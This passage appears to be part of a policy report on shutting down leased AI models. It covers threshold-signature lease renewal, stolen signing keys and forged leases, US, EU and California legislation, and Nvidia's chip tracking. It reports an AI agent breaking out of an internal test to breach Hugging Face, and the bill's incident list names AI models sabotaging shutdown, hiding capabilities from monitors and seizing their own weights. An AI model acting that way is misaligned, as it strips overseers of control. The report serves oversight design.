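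Nobody ever reassembles the key. In the toy version, someone could divide a partial signature by the hash and recover the share. Real schemes such as BLS signatures multiply points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse that. The dealer is still a weakness because it has the whole key, but holders who don't trust a dealer can generate their shares jointly.

With this arrangement, any three of the five holders can keep the model running by renewing its lease. If three refuse, the remaining two can't renew it, so the model stops when the lease ends. In general, if renewal requires *k* of *n* holders, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the model.

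The next table shows why three is a sensible threshold for five holders. Suppose the holders fail independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing to sign (through a lost key, a mistake or political pressure) and a 5 percent chance of having its key stolen.

| Arrangement | Holders needed to stop the model | Chance of a wrongful stop | Keys a thief needs | Chance a thief gets enough |
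|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |

In practice, the holders' failures are unlikely to be independent. If all five holders are agencies of one government, a single order can make them all refuse, and the arrangement is no safer than having one holder. For a model leased to an allied country, the custodian's side and the ally could choose two holders each and agree on a neutral fifth. If the two sides then disagreed about whether to stop the model, the neutral holder would decide.

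This protection means the custodian can no longer switch the model off on its own, even when a customer doesn't pay. It could regain this ability by also requiring its own signature on every lease, but then its mistakes would again stop the model.

Control of the key that decrypts the weights also has to be divided. The program needs that key whenever it restarts, so a custodian that runs the key server alone could stop the model at the next reboot by withholding the key, whatever the five holders decide. Each holder also needs its own access to the attestations and usage records, because a holder that signs whatever the custodian forwards adds no protection.

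### Lost keys, stolen keys and emergency renewal

When a switch works by withholding permission, losing the signing key stops every model, but a thief who steals the key can keep a model running. The theft doesn't let the thief stop anyone's model directly, but an extortionist who locks the custodian out of its signing servers could stop every customer's models. With 24-hour leases renewed hourly, the custodian would have about 23 hours to recover before the first model stopped.

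Losing the private keys is most serious when the switch is in the chip. In Petrie's design, the circuit contains the public key, so an attacker who destroyed every copy of the private keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, strict physical access controls and certified hardware security modules, which store keys and sign with them without releasing them. However, each backup is another target for a thief. A leased model is easier to recover, because the custodian can build a new image with a new public key and have the operator install it.

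A threshold scheme needs fewer backups, since a 3-of-5 group can lose two shares and still sign. The three remaining holders should then quickly create five new shares of the same key, because losing one more would leave them unable to sign. This doesn't change the public key in the chips. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so a thief who has stolen two of the old ones can't use them, as long as the holders destroy the rest.

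If a thief has the whole key, new shares don't help. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. For a leased model, the custodian can set its key server to reject the old program. However, an operator with a stolen key won't install the new program and can keep the old copy running on forged leases until the machine next restarts.

Honest operators need a way to renew when the normal channel fails for longer than the lease lasts. The custodian could give each one a sealed emergency lease in advance, but a hostile operator would open it as soon as the custodian refused a normal renewal. With a seven-day emergency lease and a 24-hour normal one, that operator could keep using the model for up to eight days after a decision to stop. It would be safer to let two of the five holders sign emergency leases with a separate key. The program would accept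 only one such lease a month, with a small token limit, so a thief with two keys would gain little.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have so far asked for the ability to stop AI systems or for ways to find smuggled chips, but not for a hardware off-switch.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Must hardware enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | In committee | Ability to stop a model and cut off its users | No |
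| Chip Security Act, US | Part of the annual defence bill, not yet passed | A way to detect diverted chips, with no off-switch | No, though hardware is one option |
| AI Act, European Union | In force, with high-risk duties postponed | A stop function for the people overseeing a high-risk system | No |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Ability to shut down a model completely | No |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

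The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the closest of the American proposals to a general off-switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

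The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain a "technical capability" to stop inference, suspend users and shut the system down. The bill doesn't prescribe how, so ordinary server software would do.

The department could also order a company to throttle or stop a system after a "covered incident". The definition includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
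- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

The list does not include unpaid bills or trade disputes, which limits political misuse. But the order is available only after the department determines that an incident has occurred, so it could not prevent a first incident.

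Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue from the system would owe that full amount after 25 days.

The bill fits leased models imperfectly. It would probably cover a developer that sells its model online and also leases copies, and nothing in the text exempts copies on customers' machines. The developer would need something like a lease to stop those copies. A developer that only leases its model might not be covered, because it doesn't operate the model itself. An operator that uses a leased copy only for its own staff might not be covered either. The department could change these definitions each year, and would have to consider how companies make their weights available.

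According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He and Moran had introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the agent broke out of an internal test that used an unreleased model.

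#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with the location of chips and does not cover what they run. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's version requires exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The budget office expects the export control agency to need ten more staff for the work.

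An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip if the Commerce Department chose inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections when they ought to be random, since an owner with advance notice can move the evidence. Rehman, who has no legal background, also criticises the deadlines. The first mechanisms would be due a year after enactment, rather than the 180 days in the original bill. The department would then have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

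The measure has moved quickly since November. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on 8 December that the published text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week.

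#### The EU and California

The European Union's AI Act instead gives the switch to the people who oversee a high-risk system. Article 14 requires that they be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. The overseers usually work for the organisation using the system, so the law protects that organisation from the system and gives an outside custodian no right to intervene.

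The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A company that builds a medical product on a leased model will have to make sure that the product is also in a safe state after the lease expires.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

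### Appeals and harm to users

Suppose a hospital uses a leased model to read scans overnight, and the lease expires at two in the morning. The model stops partway through reading scans, and there may be no radiologist in the building because the hospital relied on the model.

The US bill would give such a hospital limited help. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and it could require moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. After a shutdown order, the company would have to notify users "to the extent practicable".

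Only the company could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The request to reconsider would not suspend the order. The department would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. If the department refused, a mistaken shutdown could continue until a court ended it.

Stopping a model before a dispute is settled makes sense when the model is out of control, but little sense when the dispute is over an unpaid invoice. A lease contract can have the holders renew as usual while an arbitrator settles a commercial dispute, but refuse at once if the model itself is dangerous.

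The hospital can also prepare. When an hourly renewal of a 24-hour lease fails, the program still has about 23 hours left and can display a warning immediately. That is enough time to call in staff or start a fallback model, preferably from another supplier, because an earlier version from the same developer may have the same fault. The hospital can know that the fallback works only by occasionally switching off the main model.

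### Nvidia, China and the chip industry

The dispute over tracking and kill switches became a diplomatic problem for Nvidia on 31 July 2025, when the Chip Security Act was still new. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company that day to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it sold in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, as well as claims that remote-shutdown technology was ready.

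Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit a built-in way to disable a chip.

That argument is strongest against a hidden command that turns chips off. With a licence that expires, an attacker who steals the signing key can only keep chips running. But an attacker who destroys the key can still disable them all, so Reber's objection still applies. A Chinese buyer also has little means of verifying Nvidia's denial, because the company controls its own firmware.

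In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the chip measures proposed for the American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

In the United States, the argument has mostly been about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions that "of course" the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

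Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account also concerns tracking, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia thinks an off-switch is practical. He plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to the chip-level licensing described earlier than anything now before Congress.

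#### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence product makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. Announced in December 2025, it monitors the health of GPUs across a customer's data centres and checks their integrity. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026, at no cost, for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

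A software agent on each system sends operating data to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. The data include IP addresses and time stamps, according to the stock-market site Parameter. These can indicate which country a chip is in, though an owner could disguise an IP address by routing traffic through another country.

The link is read-only. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia can't use the service to change a GPU's settings, and the company stresses that it contains no kill switch. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) also reported that assurance at launch.

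Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits, began as an optional service. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software if they are outside the United States. Nvidia has therefore accepted compulsory tracking for some customers while still rejecting an off-switch.

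Fleet Intelligence reports the condition and location of chips. It does not replace a meter for a leased model, because a custodian needs to know which model ran and how many tokens it processed.

### Sovereignty and access

For a country that imports AI, each of these controls gives a foreign company or government a say in whether that country's services run. Few countries have an alternative, according to Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. According to research Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Most countries can't train a leading model themselves, so they either send their data to a foreign provider or download a model with open weights.

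Open weights are the better choice for sovereignty, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a country has already downloaded. Developers hesitate to publish their strongest models for the same reason. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed safety training from a commercial model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Gomes thinks that restricting access alone would backfire because users would turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker. Gomes would instead let weights circulate widely on hardware that verifies how people use them. Supporters of leasing argue similarly that a developer who would never publish a model might still lend it if able to meter and stop it.

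Whether a lease reduces a country's sovereignty depends on what it replaces. A lease preserves more sovereignty than an online service, because the country's data stays at home and, if the developer cuts the country off, the model runs until the lease ends instead of stopping at the next request. It preserves clearly less than an open model of equal ability. If the country would otherwise have no comparable model, it gains something useful but may come to depend on it.

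A switch in the chip is harder to justify to an importing country because it would also stop models the country itself trained on hardware it paid for, and the country might get no new model in return. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to controlling AI through its hardware.

Threshold signatures could make a lease more acceptable to such a country, since its own key holders and a neutral one could keep the model running against the developer's wishes. But the developer agreed to lend the model because it could shut the model down. The better the borrowing country can protect itself against a shutdown, the less reason the developer has to share its most dangerous models.
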